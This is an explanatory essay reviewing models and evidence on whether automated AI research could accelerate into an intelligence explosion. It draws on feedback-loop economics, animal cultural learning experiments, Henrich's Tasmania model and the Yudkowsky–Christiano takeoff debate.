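The constant δ is a researcher's productivity. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a constant number of human researchers, φ is 1 − β, so any increase in difficulty makes the doublings longer.

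Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, and that A is the efficiency of its software. Doubling A doubles AI labour, so L rises with A and φ becomes 1 + λ − β. The doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. According to Chan and colleagues, progress fades if r is below 1, keeps its pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1.

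Although r and φ cross 1 together, they are different quantities. In the notation used here, the relation Li and colleagues give is φ = 1 + β(r − 1). With r = 1.4 and β = 1, φ is 1.4 and each doubling takes about three quarters as long as the last. With the same r and β = 0.1, φ is 1.04 and each doubling is less than 3 percent shorter than the last.

This model assumes that AI already does all the research and that enough copies of an AI can replace a better one. Ord points out that it describes an efficiency explosion, in which the AI needs less computing power to run but doesn't become more intelligent. He sees it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But Chan and colleagues list obstacles that the basic equation leaves out and that would make progress slower than in the model, including limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard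 to automate, and slow processes such as long training runs.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) drops the assumption about copies. In its model, research consists of many tasks, all of which must be done. AI can do a growing share of them, and efficiency determines how much work it does per unit of computing. Better efficiency alone isn't enough, because the tasks left to humans limit total output. If humans must do a tenth of the work and nothing can substitute for it, even unlimited AI labour can raise output only tenfold.

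Automating more tasks isn't enough either, because it spreads the same computers over more work. Acceleration lasts only if both improve fast enough, and the slower one limits the pace. It can last even if humans always keep some tasks, provided their share shrinks quickly. Tadepalli holds the computers and the human staff constant, and assumes that a given percentage gain in technology always has the same proportional effects. He also leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training.

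*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks the feedback into links. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. The strength of a loop is the product of its links' elasticities, and φ is the sum of the strengths of all the loops.

To take made-up numbers, suppose that 1 percent better algorithms directly speed up algorithmic progress by 0.4 percent, by helping people find more improvements. Suppose they also make AI 0.8 percent more capable, and that each 1 percent gain in AI capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.9 percent. Then φ is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.12, and growth accelerates. If the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress falls from 0.9 to 0.7, φ falls to 0.96 and growth slows down. A shortage of human judgement, experiments or data could weaken one of these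 effects.

φ can therefore be above 1 for a while and then drop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training an AI needs two processes that each use half the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process becomes free, total efficiency merely doubles. Progress then waits for the other process.

Additional feedback loops can also raise φ. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a loop through money, since a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth in its model becomes explosive if this loop and the loops between fields of research together overcome diminishing returns. A software loop too weak to accelerate by itself might accelerate with help from these other loops, though building the extra hardware takes longer than changing software.

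### What evidence has to supply

Picking a historical curve that looks similar is not a way to find φ. Yudkowsky points out that exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in Elo, while exponentially more investment has given chipmakers exponentially more transistors. Neither is the law of growth for minds. He recommends modelling the causes, such as how chess programs improve with computing power and with programmers' time.

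Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no measurement over a finite period can confirm or rule out a later divergence. For example, growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third is accelerating, but it never diverges if that pattern continues.

Li and colleagues calculate how long it would take to detect acceleration. In their model, improvements arrive at random, and the observer sees every one and knows both the starting pace and the acceleration to look for, which is much more than real observers know. With illustrative values and improvements of 1 percent each, the observer can tell acceleration from steady growth with 95 percent confidence after about 6.6 months, about ten months before the divergence. If each improvement doubles capability, detection takes about 17 months and comes less than two months before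 the divergence.

For animals and human cultures, the main quantities are f, how much knowledge survives each generation, and g, how much the existing stock adds to new discoveries. When f + g is close to 1, both must be estimated precisely. An estimate of 0.98 ± 0.03 for the sum is compatible with both a ceiling of 20c and endless growth.

For AI, the evidence has to supply:

- the present value of φ on a stated measure of capability, which in the research models means knowing λ, β and how much AI adds to research
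- how φ changes as AI improves and the remaining bottlenecks matter more
- the present pace of improvement, which sets the clock
- the time one trip around the loop takes, and how short it can become
- how far capability can rise before it meets a ceiling.

AI companies hold much of the relevant data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

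## Do animals lose what they learn, and what lets learning build up?

Yudkowsky's second premise, that what an animal learns dies with it, isn't strictly true, because transmission fidelity is above zero in some species besides our own. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque named Imo started dipping sweet potatoes in a stream and wiping the sand off with her free hand. Within ten years macaques were also washing potatoes in the sea between bites, perhaps for the flavour. By the 1980s some stole potatoes that others had washed, and some dug pools where thieves wouldn't see them. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) recounts this history alongside that of Savannah sparrow and humpback whale songs, whose changes researchers have tracked over decades.

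Chimpanzees have more documented traditions than any other non-human animal. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) cites a count of 39 behaviours, including kinds of tool use, grooming and courtship, that are common in some communities and absent from others for no obvious ecological reason. The list of species with traditions is still growing. In *Food culture as a mechanism of social bonding and social identity* (2026), it includes birds, fish and invertebrates as well as primates and whales.

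So some of what animals learn outlives them. It doesn't follow that the next generation starts from a higher point.

### Copying or reinventing?

A behaviour can last for generations even if no animal copies how it is done. A young chimpanzee that sees others eating nuts beside a pile of stones learns that nuts are food and where to find them. It may then work out how to crack them for itself, as each generation did before it. Supporters of the "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis think apes maintain their traditions this way. The zone is everything a member of the species could invent without copying the technique, so these traditions can never include a technique outside it.

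Captive apes provide the main evidence. Some have cracked nuts or scooped up algae as wild chimpanzees do, without having seen it done. In one study collected in *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, chimpanzees with no trained demonstrator to copy eventually found every method of getting at the bait except unscrewing and sucking.

A harder test is whether animals can learn from others something they fail to invent on their own. Two research teams published such tests on the same day in March 2024.

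Bridges and colleagues built a puzzle box for bumblebees. A bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red tab that uncovered sugar water. Three colonies without a trained bee had access to closed boxes, two of them for 36 hours over 12 days and the third for 72 hours over 24 days. No bee opened a box. Even training was difficult, and the experimenters had to put a reward under the blue tab at first and then phase it out. They then let 15 untrained bees forage beside trained ones for up to 13 hours each. Five learned to open the box, although they never got a reward for moving the blue tab. All five had followed bees that squeezed past both tabs in one movement. Five others were paired with bees that pushed the tabs separately, and none of them learned to open the box.

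The results from the control colonies don't rule out that one bee in a million would solve the box alone. But an earlier study found that bumblebees spend about eight days as foragers on average, and none more than 22, so the longest control test gave the bees more time than they normally have.

The chimpanzee experiment, which van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, took place at a sanctuary in Zambia. The apparatus worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in a hole and push the drawer back, and then it got food. For three months, 66 chimpanzees in two groups had the machine and plenty of balls, and not one of them worked it. They did want the peanuts, since both groups at some point broke the lid off and helped themselves.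 (Thieves later took many of the recordings from this phase, so part of the evidence for how hard the chimpanzees tried is the researchers' own observation.)

The researchers then trained one female in each group and ran 39 two-hour sessions per group. Fourteen of the other 64 chimpanzees learned the skill, all after watching at least nine successful attempts. Rachel learned after watching nine and went on to work the machine 926 times. Renate, one of the chimpanzees who never learned, watched 406 times.

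These results count against the claim that apes can't learn a technique they wouldn't invent themselves, though three months is short compared with a chimpanzee's life. But *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that four chimpanzees failed to learn stone flaking when tested with six kinds of social information. If only about a fifth of chimpanzees pick up a hard skill, a group of four could easily include none that would.

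In both of the 2024 experiments, people invented the techniques, and the animals showed that they could learn them from one another. For learning to accumulate, an animal must also improve a technique and others must adopt the improvement. Bumblebee colonies in temperate regions also die out each year, and the queens that start new ones may have had little chance to learn from experienced foragers. A species that is good at copying can therefore still lose its techniques each year.

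### Improvements that run out

Homing pigeons come closer to the whole process. Bridges and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of pigeons repeatedly flew home from an unfamiliar place while the experimenters gradually replaced experienced birds with new ones. These changing pairs found efficient routes sooner than fixed pairs or birds flying alone. Each newcomer introduced some variation in the route, and the pair kept the changes that shortened it.

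The process needs very little intelligence. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduces the same gains over generations with simulated navigators that have no sophisticated communication or thought. However faithfully pigeons pass on their routes, the improvements soon run out, because a route home can't be shorter than a straight line. One bird could in principle have found the final route by itself.

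*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex, 2022) distinguishes two types of accumulation. In Type I, a population gets better at using natural effects it already exploits. In Type II, it begins to exploit new ones. Carving a sharper point on a wooden spear would be Type I, and discovering that fire hardens the point would be closer to Type II. Derex argues that Type II makes human culture open-ended, because each new effect gives people something else to refine.

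According to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), the evolutionary anthropologist Thomas Morgan and the biologist Marcus Feldman go further and deny that accumulation itself is special to humans. They point to humpback songs, which spread between groups and become more complex, and to leafcutter ants. A young leafcutter queen carries a mouthful of her mother's fungus to her new colony, and after millions of years of this the farmed fungus differs genetically from the wild kind. They also compare culture with parental effects and with epigenetic inheritance, in which offspring inherit changes in how genes are used without changes in the DNA. Both can accumulate across generations in animals but eventually stop, whereas human culture, in Morgan's words, "never has to stop, it just keeps going."

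Morgan argues that the way animals think about their actions limits what their cultures can become. Animals may be unable to imagine long sequences of actions, or goals inside other goals. A person making breakfast gathers equipment, measures and cooks ingredients, and serves the result, and each of these has steps of its own. People can keep adding steps and levels almost without limit.

The leafcutter case is weak evidence about learning, because the queen passes on a living fungus, and it is the fungus that evolves. The whale case is better evidence, but it is hard to say whether a more complex song is an improvement, and researchers can't test wild humpbacks with puzzle boxes.

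Other researchers doubt that animal cultures accumulate much. *The transition from animal to human culture* argues that animal traditions persist but generally don't improve or become more complex. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) contrasted bounded ape culture with unbounded human culture before Morgan and Feldman did. It treats most apparent accumulation in apes as reinvention with some social help, though it acknowledges contrary evidence. *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees* (2025) describes humans as differing from their relatives mainly in copying mechanism and scale.

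The dispute is therefore mostly about where animal traditions level off. Sceptics put the limit at what one animal could invent, and Morgan and Feldman put it somewhat higher. Neither side thinks chimpanzee culture has grown steadily more powerful for a million years.

It is also hard to tell whether growth is open-ended. In the leaky-stock model, growth toward a distant ceiling can look much like growth without one, so the human record can show that any ceiling is very high, but not that there is none. Open-ended growth also needn't speed up, as the example of the imaginary community with perfect transmission showed.

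### How much has to survive?

Lewis and Laland built a simulation to find out which processes matter most for accumulation. The simulated group starts with two of ten possible basic traits. At each step, it invents a basic trait from scratch, combines two existing traits, modifies a trait, or loses one. Each trait has a usefulness score, and less useful traits are more likely to be lost. Lewis and Laland varied the probabilities of these four events and simulated 560 cultures for 5,000 steps each.

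The loss rate mattered most, explaining 75 percent of the variation in a combined measure of how numerous, complex and useful the traits were. The rate of combination explained 30 percent by itself, modification about 10, and invention from scratch had no significant effect. These shares overlap because the four probabilities add up to 1. Complex culture appeared only when the loss rate was 0.5 or lower, with a large jump as the rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

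That threshold follows from how the model is set up, so it doesn't measure how accurately a species has to copy. Each step normally adds or removes one trait, so gains and losses cancel at a loss rate of 0.5. At 0.4 the group gains about one trait every five steps, or up to 1,000 in a full run. Lewis and Laland also ran a version in which the rates varied independently, and loss was still involved in all the strongest effects. But they noted that nobody had measured typical transmission fidelity in different species. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, whose model also lets brain size evolve, has a much stricter threshold. Fidelity must exceed about 0.85 if social learning is already widespread, and must be close to perfect if most animals start out learning alone. If something like this is right, it might help explain why accumulation is rare, since a species gains little from slightly better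 copying until it already copies well.

In Lewis and Laland's simulation, low loss didn't guarantee that the number of traits would grow rapidly. They compared two settings with the same loss rate of 0.4, assuming that a group with more traits also has more events per unit of time. The number of traits levelled off when invention from scratch was common and combination was rare, but it grew exponentially into the hundreds when combination and modification were common.

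The reason is that the ten basic traits run out, whereas combinations supply material for more combinations. Ten separate items can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. Real growth is slower because most pairs of real tools are useless together, but combining existing knowledge can still speed up discovery. This effect was g in the leaky-stock model.

In *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise* (2023), the philosopher Kim Sterelny gives the example of cord. Once people could make it, perhaps for snares, they could also make nets, bags, bows, fitted clothes and simple shelters. The more plants people know, the more likely it is that someone knows one suitable for glue. Background knowledge also helps people learn new things faster, which can partly make up for having more knowledge to pass on.

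Sterelny agrees that each generation must reliably acquire what the last one knew, but he disputes the usual view that this generally requires accurate imitation. Nobody can make a handaxe by repeating another person's movements, because every stone has a different shape and breaks differently. A tracker has to interpret combinations of prints that no teacher showed her. People acquire such skills by practising with suitable materials, among experts, in relative safety. A community's knowledge of plants also poses a problem for tests like the puzzle box, because an observant person could discover any single fact in it, but nobody could discover hundreds or thousands in one lifetime.

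This objection applies to copying movements, but transmission fidelity as defined here covers any route by which knowledge survives. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists several that humans have added, including shared attention and language, and later teaching and breaking tasks into simpler steps. In many hunter-gatherer societies, adults teach mainly by letting children watch, sometimes slowing their movements down. Explicit instruction is more common among many herding peoples, and compulsory schooling came with the Industrial Revolution. So part of what people accumulated was better ways to pass on knowledge, which raise fidelity without any change in the brain.

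### When there are too few learners

Human knowledge can also shrink. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that this happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. People there had made bone tools for at least 8,000 years before the separation was complete. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about two dozen kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

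Henrich's explanation begins with a population in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original. A few are better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. Let N be the number of learners, α the amount by which the most typical copy falls short, and β how widely the copies vary. The average skill then changes in each generation by

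−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the skill lost through imperfect copying. The second is the skill gained because the population has many attempts to choose from. Variation between copies helps because it makes an unusually good copy more likely. Skill improves if N is above e^(α/β − 0.577) and decays if N is below it.

The critical population is about 620 learners for a skill with α/β = 7, about 1,670 for one with a ratio of 8, and about 4,550 for one with a ratio of 9. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 people learning any given craft. In his model, a group of that size would keep improving the first skill but slowly lose the other two, even if its ancestors had practised them well as part of a larger network. This fits the odd finding that Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared.

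In the model, if harder skills have larger values of α/β, a population can also advance only as far as the hardest skills it is large enough to maintain. Maintaining a skill whose α/β is one unit higher requires a population 2.7 times as large.

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed. In response, Henrich compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and has similar food sources. The people there had bows, nets, barbed spears, bone tools and sewn bark canoes. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and were in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it harder to blame the climate, but two places aren't enough to separate the effect of population size from that of their other differences. Henrich also thinks the Tasmanians stopped fishing, because fish bones disappear from their sites about 3,800 years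 ago. Another researcher thinks the earlier bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. Henrich says his argument doesn't depend on fishing, since it would be just as puzzling if the Tasmanians had never developed it.

Critics argue that the model links population size to cultural complexity only under implausible conditions, and that the link conflicts with evidence from archaeology and from living hunter-gatherers. One questionable assumption is that every learner can identify and watch the best practitioner on the island. Henrich also assumed that the spread of copies has a long upper tail, which makes outstanding copies fairly common in large groups. Extra learners would help less if the spread followed a bell curve. The critical populations are only illustrations without estimates of α and β for particular tools, which Henrich hoped experimental archaeologists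 would provide.

*Understanding Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016), a reply to critics, cites laboratory evidence about group size. Researchers can vary one thing at a time in the laboratory, though the results can't show what happened in Tasmania.

### Chains of people

In a typical experiment of this kind, one participant makes a paper aeroplane or a basket, the next learns from the result and makes another, and so on along a chain. The researchers check whether the later ones work better. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such studies, reports that improvement over these "generations" is more likely when participants can teach or talk to each other, when groups are larger, and when groups are only partly connected.

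People can also improve something without understanding it. In one study, participants made a wheel run faster over several generations but didn't learn the physics behind their solutions. This only requires people to copy the versions that work best.

In these experiments, better transmission and larger groups do help, as the two models predict. But the experiments don't measure how large the effects are in a real society. A laboratory chain of participants works for hours on one small problem, and its gains may stop because the paper aeroplane is about as good as it can get.

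Copying others faithfully can also make it harder for a population to adapt. Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2022), in *The experimental evolution of human culture*, placed 4,800 people in 180 simulated populations. Each person had to say whether a display contained more blue or more yellow dots, and the right answer switched every ten generations. Some people saw the dots. Others saw only what earlier participants had chosen, though in some versions they could pay to see the dots too. Most people who learned socially followed the majority closely, which made their population do worse when the answer switched. A minority who persistently disagreed kept alternatives available. The experiment tested how well populations follow a changing world, not whether they accumulate skill, but it shows why perfect copying isn't ideal for building knowledge, since people need to keep most of what they inherit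 but drop what no longer works.

### A weaker premise

The example of a cat whose knowledge all dies with it fits macaques, chimpanzees and whales poorly. A more accurate second premise would be that animals pass on some of what they learn, but that this shared knowledge soon stops growing, often at a level one animal could have reached alone.

The change weakens Yudkowsky's argument less than it might seem. In the leaky-stock model, a species that keeps half of its knowledge reaches a ceiling only twice as high as one that keeps none, so partial transmission is compatible with a huge gap between animals and people. But the change does undercut the idea that humans went from accumulating no knowledge to accumulating some. Our ancestors probably had traditions too, and the step that mattered may have been a modest rise in how much knowledge survived or in how readily one discovery led to another.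 The comparison with animals therefore doesn't explain why human accumulation didn't level off where theirs did.

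## Why did humans pull so far ahead of chimpanzees?

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago. Humans have since built spacecraft, while chimpanzees still crack nuts with stones. People who forecast AI often cite this gap as evidence that a small change to a mind can have an enormous effect. But what the gap implies for AI depends on its cause. If humans got ahead because of better brains, a better-designed AI might pull ahead of us in the same way. But the cause may instead have been that humans began to accumulate knowledge, which could be a one-time gain that AI can't repeat.

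### What a bigger brain was worth

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he doubts that size alone explains much. Organs can grow quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons also roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, without producing anything like language or mathematics. Much of the human advantage must therefore lie in how the brain works, which Yudkowsky calls its algorithms.

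Brain size is still informative because the human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to the immune system, for example. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19 percent. If more thinking brought no benefit, the body would do better to use the saved energy elsewhere, and the brain would shrink. Instead, brains grew as their algorithms improved. Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Similarly, efficient lamps can lead people to use so much more light that they spend more on it than before.

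A better algorithm may also have been more useful in a bigger brain, just as a change that makes everything a company does 1 percent better is worth about a hundred times as much to a billion-dollar company as to a ten-million-dollar one. Yudkowsky thinks a feedback loop between better algorithms and bigger brains may have helped drive the growth of human brains, but he sees no way to measure how strong it was.

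We can infer the direction of returns from the brain-size argument, but very little about their magnitude. Big heads make childbirth difficult, so the birth canal may have stopped brains from growing even though more brain would still have been useful. But Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than we do, which suggests that selection for brain size alone hasn't been strong recently. Success in thinking also isn't the same as success in reproducing. For example, the mathematician John von Neumann had one child, though many colleagues considered him the cleverest person alive.

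Yudkowsky's main lesson for AI is that greater intelligence need not require exponentially more hardware. The evolution from *Australopithecus* to humans didn't require a brain a hundred times as large. An AI might therefore make large gains with better algorithms on existing computers.

That shows such a path exists for brains, but AI developers may not have followed it. Astral Codex Ten notes that the language model GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2.

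### How strong was selection?

In 2008, Yudkowsky assumed that natural selection had worked on our ancestors' brains with roughly constant strength. His 2013 paper drops that assumption. It starts from three points in the fossil record, with 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If brains had become ten times harder to improve at each step, we would expect the second step to have taken much longer than the first.

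Yudkowsky admits that nobody knows whether those two steps were equally large. He relies more on a graph of brain size over time, which rises roughly linearly or slightly faster. But the argument depends on progress per unit of selection, and even a perfect graph would show only progress per year.

If selection on brains became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus* appeared, the last 1.8 million years would contain as much of that selection as 1.8 billion years at the old rate, which is longer than animals have existed.

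Yudkowsky thinks selection on brains almost certainly increased, though he doesn't say by how much. The more our ancestors did with their brains, the more their success depended on having good ones, whereas a scorpion's success depends more on its armour. He also cites evidence that human genes have changed up to a hundred times faster since farming began, although many of those changes probably involved traits like the ability to digest milk.

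He still thinks, based on population genetics, that returns can't have fallen very far. A mutation that raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population. In a population of N, spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With N = 10,000 and a 1 percent advantage, the mutation has a 2 percent chance of spreading and takes about 1,840 generations, or 46,000 years, to do so. With a hundredth of that advantage, the chance falls to 0.02 percent and the time rises to 4.6 million years. The mutations that improved our brains must therefore have given their carriers a real advantage.

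This reasoning has two gaps. First, as Yudkowsky points out, an advantage in reproduction may exaggerate an advantage in thinking. If everyone wants the cleverest mate available, being slightly cleverer can bring many more children. Second, the formula applies only to mutations that occur. Useful mutations might have become much rarer while staying just as valuable, in which case each improvement would have required a longer search.

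Yudkowsky also argues from the absence of rivals. If intelligence gets harder to improve as it rises, lagging species should catch up with the leader, and chimpanzees should have had some simple form of language by the time our ancestors had full grammar. He contrasts intelligence with poison, which millions of species use without any one of them being far ahead of the rest. But humans did have close rivals. Neanderthals survived until roughly 40,000 years ago, and competition with our ancestors may have helped drive them extinct. So the absence of rivals today is weak evidence of how hard intelligence was to improve.

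Stronger selection also weakens the case for rising returns. Brain growth may have sped up slightly only because selection grew stronger, and Yudkowsky accepts that the record would fit a constant gain per unit of selection.

A constant gain might lead to no more than exponential growth in AI capability. In the research equation introduced earlier, progress that stays constant under constant effort means β = 1. If AI then does all the research, and its research labour grows in proportion to its capability, the feedback exponent φ equals λ. If researchers never duplicate one another's work, λ is 1 and growth is exponential. If they do, λ is less than 1 and growth is slower. But φ would be higher if a mind twice as good by the measure used for fossils could do, say, ten times as much research, and we can't tell from skulls whether it could.

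### Many connected brains

In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) reject what they call the "Great Brain" theory, the idea that innate brainpower explains human success. They think people are clever mainly because they belong to a "collective brain", a network in which many people learn from one another over generations. Their earlier paper, *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016), argues that an innovation doesn't depend on a genius any more than a thought depends on one particular neuron.

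Some of their evidence concerns people who lost access to the network. Explorers with normal human brains have repeatedly failed to survive in places where local people lived comfortably, because they lacked local knowledge. Other evidence comes from ideas and inventions that several people came up with independently, such as calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection. If several people make the same discovery at about the same time, its ingredients were probably already in circulation.

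Henrich and Muthukrishna also describe a study by Winkler and colleagues that combined American patents with census data from 1880 to 1940. Counties with more people produced more patents per person, and the effect was stronger where the population was more diverse, as measured roughly by the variety of surnames. People with the same surname also produced more patents when they lived in more diverse counties, so inventive families alone don't explain the result. To get better evidence of causation, the researchers looked at immigration that depended on accidents such as famines abroad and the routes of new railways.

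People can even benefit from cultural practices they don't understand. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* draws on Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution. They argue that a population of moderately intelligent people who keep inventing and selecting practices can produce things that no genius could. The paper's example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and has to be soaked and toasted thoroughly to make it edible. Small amounts of cyanide do serious harm over the years, but people can't taste them. A clever cook who skipped the later steps because the food already tasted fine would be worse off than one who followed tradition.

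This theory also offers an explanation for large brains. They need a lot of energy, which our ancestors got partly by cooking and hunting with tools, skills that people have to learn from others. More knowledge meant more food, which could support bigger brains, which could learn more. Muthukrishna and Henrich built a simulation in which this loop takes off only under a narrow set of conditions. The loop requires accurate copying, large and well-connected groups, and reproduction that isn't too concentrated in a few individuals. It also helps if the ancestors were good at learning alone, because otherwise there was little worth copying.

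The evidence for the collective brain is good, but most of it comes from comparing people with other people. The patent study included only humans, so it can't show how much having a human brain matters. Yudkowsky imagines a device that transfers skills directly from one chimpanzee to another. He suspects that chimpanzees with this device still wouldn't understand linear algebra after a million years.

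If the collective brain explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, one AI with a somewhat better design shouldn't get far ahead while working alone. But a large population of AIs that share what they learn could become a bigger collective brain than ours, so the theory doesn't rule out fast growth.

Sharing everything can also slow a population's progress. In 1900, more than a third of the cars made in the United States were electric. Henry Ford's Model T then beat them on price and range, and electric cars largely vanished from American roads for a century. Henrich and Muthukrishna use this case to show how a well-connected population can settle on the best current option before a better one has time to develop. AIs that all adopted the same improvement at once might have the same problem.

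### Dividing the credit

Asking how much of the human advantage came from brains and how much from culture treats the two as parts of a fixed total, so the more credit culture gets for nuclear weapons, the less is left for brains. Yudkowsky compares this to a portfolio that returned 20 percent last year, in which the more the stocks earned, the less the bonds can have earned.

But brains and culture together can have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose an ape with an ordinary brain and no culture has a power of 1. A better brain alone raises this to 2. Access to a large body of knowledge alone also raises it only to 2, because the ape can't use most of it. The two together raise it to 1,000. Removing either the better brain or the culture then eliminates 99.8 percent of the total, so both sides can correctly claim that their factor accounts for nearly all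 of it.

AI forecasters need to know how much improving one ingredient would add now, given the current amount of the other. They couldn't work that out even if they knew exactly how much credit each ingredient deserved for the past.

### Can the same jump happen again?

Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that humans pulled ahead by first acquiring symbolic language and cumulative technology, two steps that can't be repeated. Later improvements only extend what is already there. For example, physicists can predict the motion of the planets more accurately than before, but they can't repeat the step from having no physics to having some.

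He adds that these leaps didn't happen soon after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as people today, yet mathematics came much later, as knowledge and tools improved each other. If so, someone who attributes the whole modern gap to a change in brains will expect too much from a similar change in an AI.

Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously and considers arguments for and against it. If people gained so much merely by starting to share knowledge, an AI can't gain the same amount by starting again. But people talk slowly and can't copy a skill from one head to another, so they may have got only 1 percent of what sharing knowledge could give. That first 1 percent might still have been worth more than all the rest. However, the printing press came long after speech and writing, and the gains that followed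 it seem to have been larger than the gains from speech and writing.

In the leaky-stock model from earlier, later gains in retention can matter more than the first. Raising the share of knowledge that survives each generation from zero to 1 percent lifts the ceiling on accumulated knowledge by only about 1 percent, while raising it from 98 to 99 percent doubles the ceiling. A population can cross the threshold into endless growth only once, but its growth can keep speeding up afterwards.

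So Vinding is right that we can't apply the ratio between humans and chimpanzees to AI and humans, but his argument doesn't show that the remaining improvements are small. An AI that could copy a skill perfectly into a thousand other AIs, for example, would be doing something no human community has done.

A similar argument appears in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, where any mind that reaches human-level general intelligence can think about anything thinkable, so even minds running on fast computers never become superintelligent. The idea has some basis in computer science, since a patient person with unlimited paper could in principle carry out any computation. Yudkowsky replies that someone who simulated von Neumann's brain by following written rules would produce the answers that brain would give without understanding any linear algebra. He thinks people are more general than chimpanzees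 but far from the limit of generality. People can't add hardware to their brains, for instance, or invent a new way of representing a problem whenever they need one.

Vinding uses chess to question how far intelligence can exceed ours. Computers first beat human novices in the 1950s but didn't officially beat the world's best player until 1997, after about four decades of better software and a millionfold increase in computing power. The highest human rating is 2,882 Elo, and he cites estimates of about 3,600 for perfect play. If those estimates are right, the best human is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner, who might be rated 300.

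The four decades show that "human level" can be a wide range. The ceiling is less informative, because even a perfect player can't do better than win or draw, and nobody knows of a comparable limit in science or engineering.

### What was evolution selecting for?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubts the comparison with chimpanzees for a different reason. He explained it in a 2018 essay on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human capability to far beyond it. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, quotes the argument at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

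Christiano notes that chimpanzees face little selection for making technology or accumulating culture. Natural selection also lacks foresight, and an individual gains little by passing knowledge on to the whole group. There might therefore have been quite simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture but never spread. Once circumstances changed and selection favored these skills, they could improve quickly. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all along. If a simple change would make their product far more useful, they should find it early, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

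Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a company that makes better and better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Once it sets one up, its sales jump from almost nothing to millions. The products were an overhang, meaning unused potential that one missing ingredient can release quickly. A company that cared about sales from the beginning would never have built up such a large overhang.

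Ngo breaks the argument into two questions:

- Are there simple changes that would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture? He gives this a probability of 50 percent.
- Will people continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs? He gives this 30 percent.

He considers three explanations for why other species have so little culture. The first, which he puts at 40 percent, is that advanced cultural skills aren't much use to an animal whose other abilities are limited. As those abilities improve, culture could suddenly become worthwhile, because slightly more accurate copying can preserve far more knowledge, as in the leaky-stock model. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* gives this some support. In its model, social learning takes hold only when individuals have a moderate amount of information,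 because those with too little provide nothing reliable to learn from and those with plenty don't need to learn from others. Humans don't fit this model well, since we are individually very capable and still learn most things from other people.

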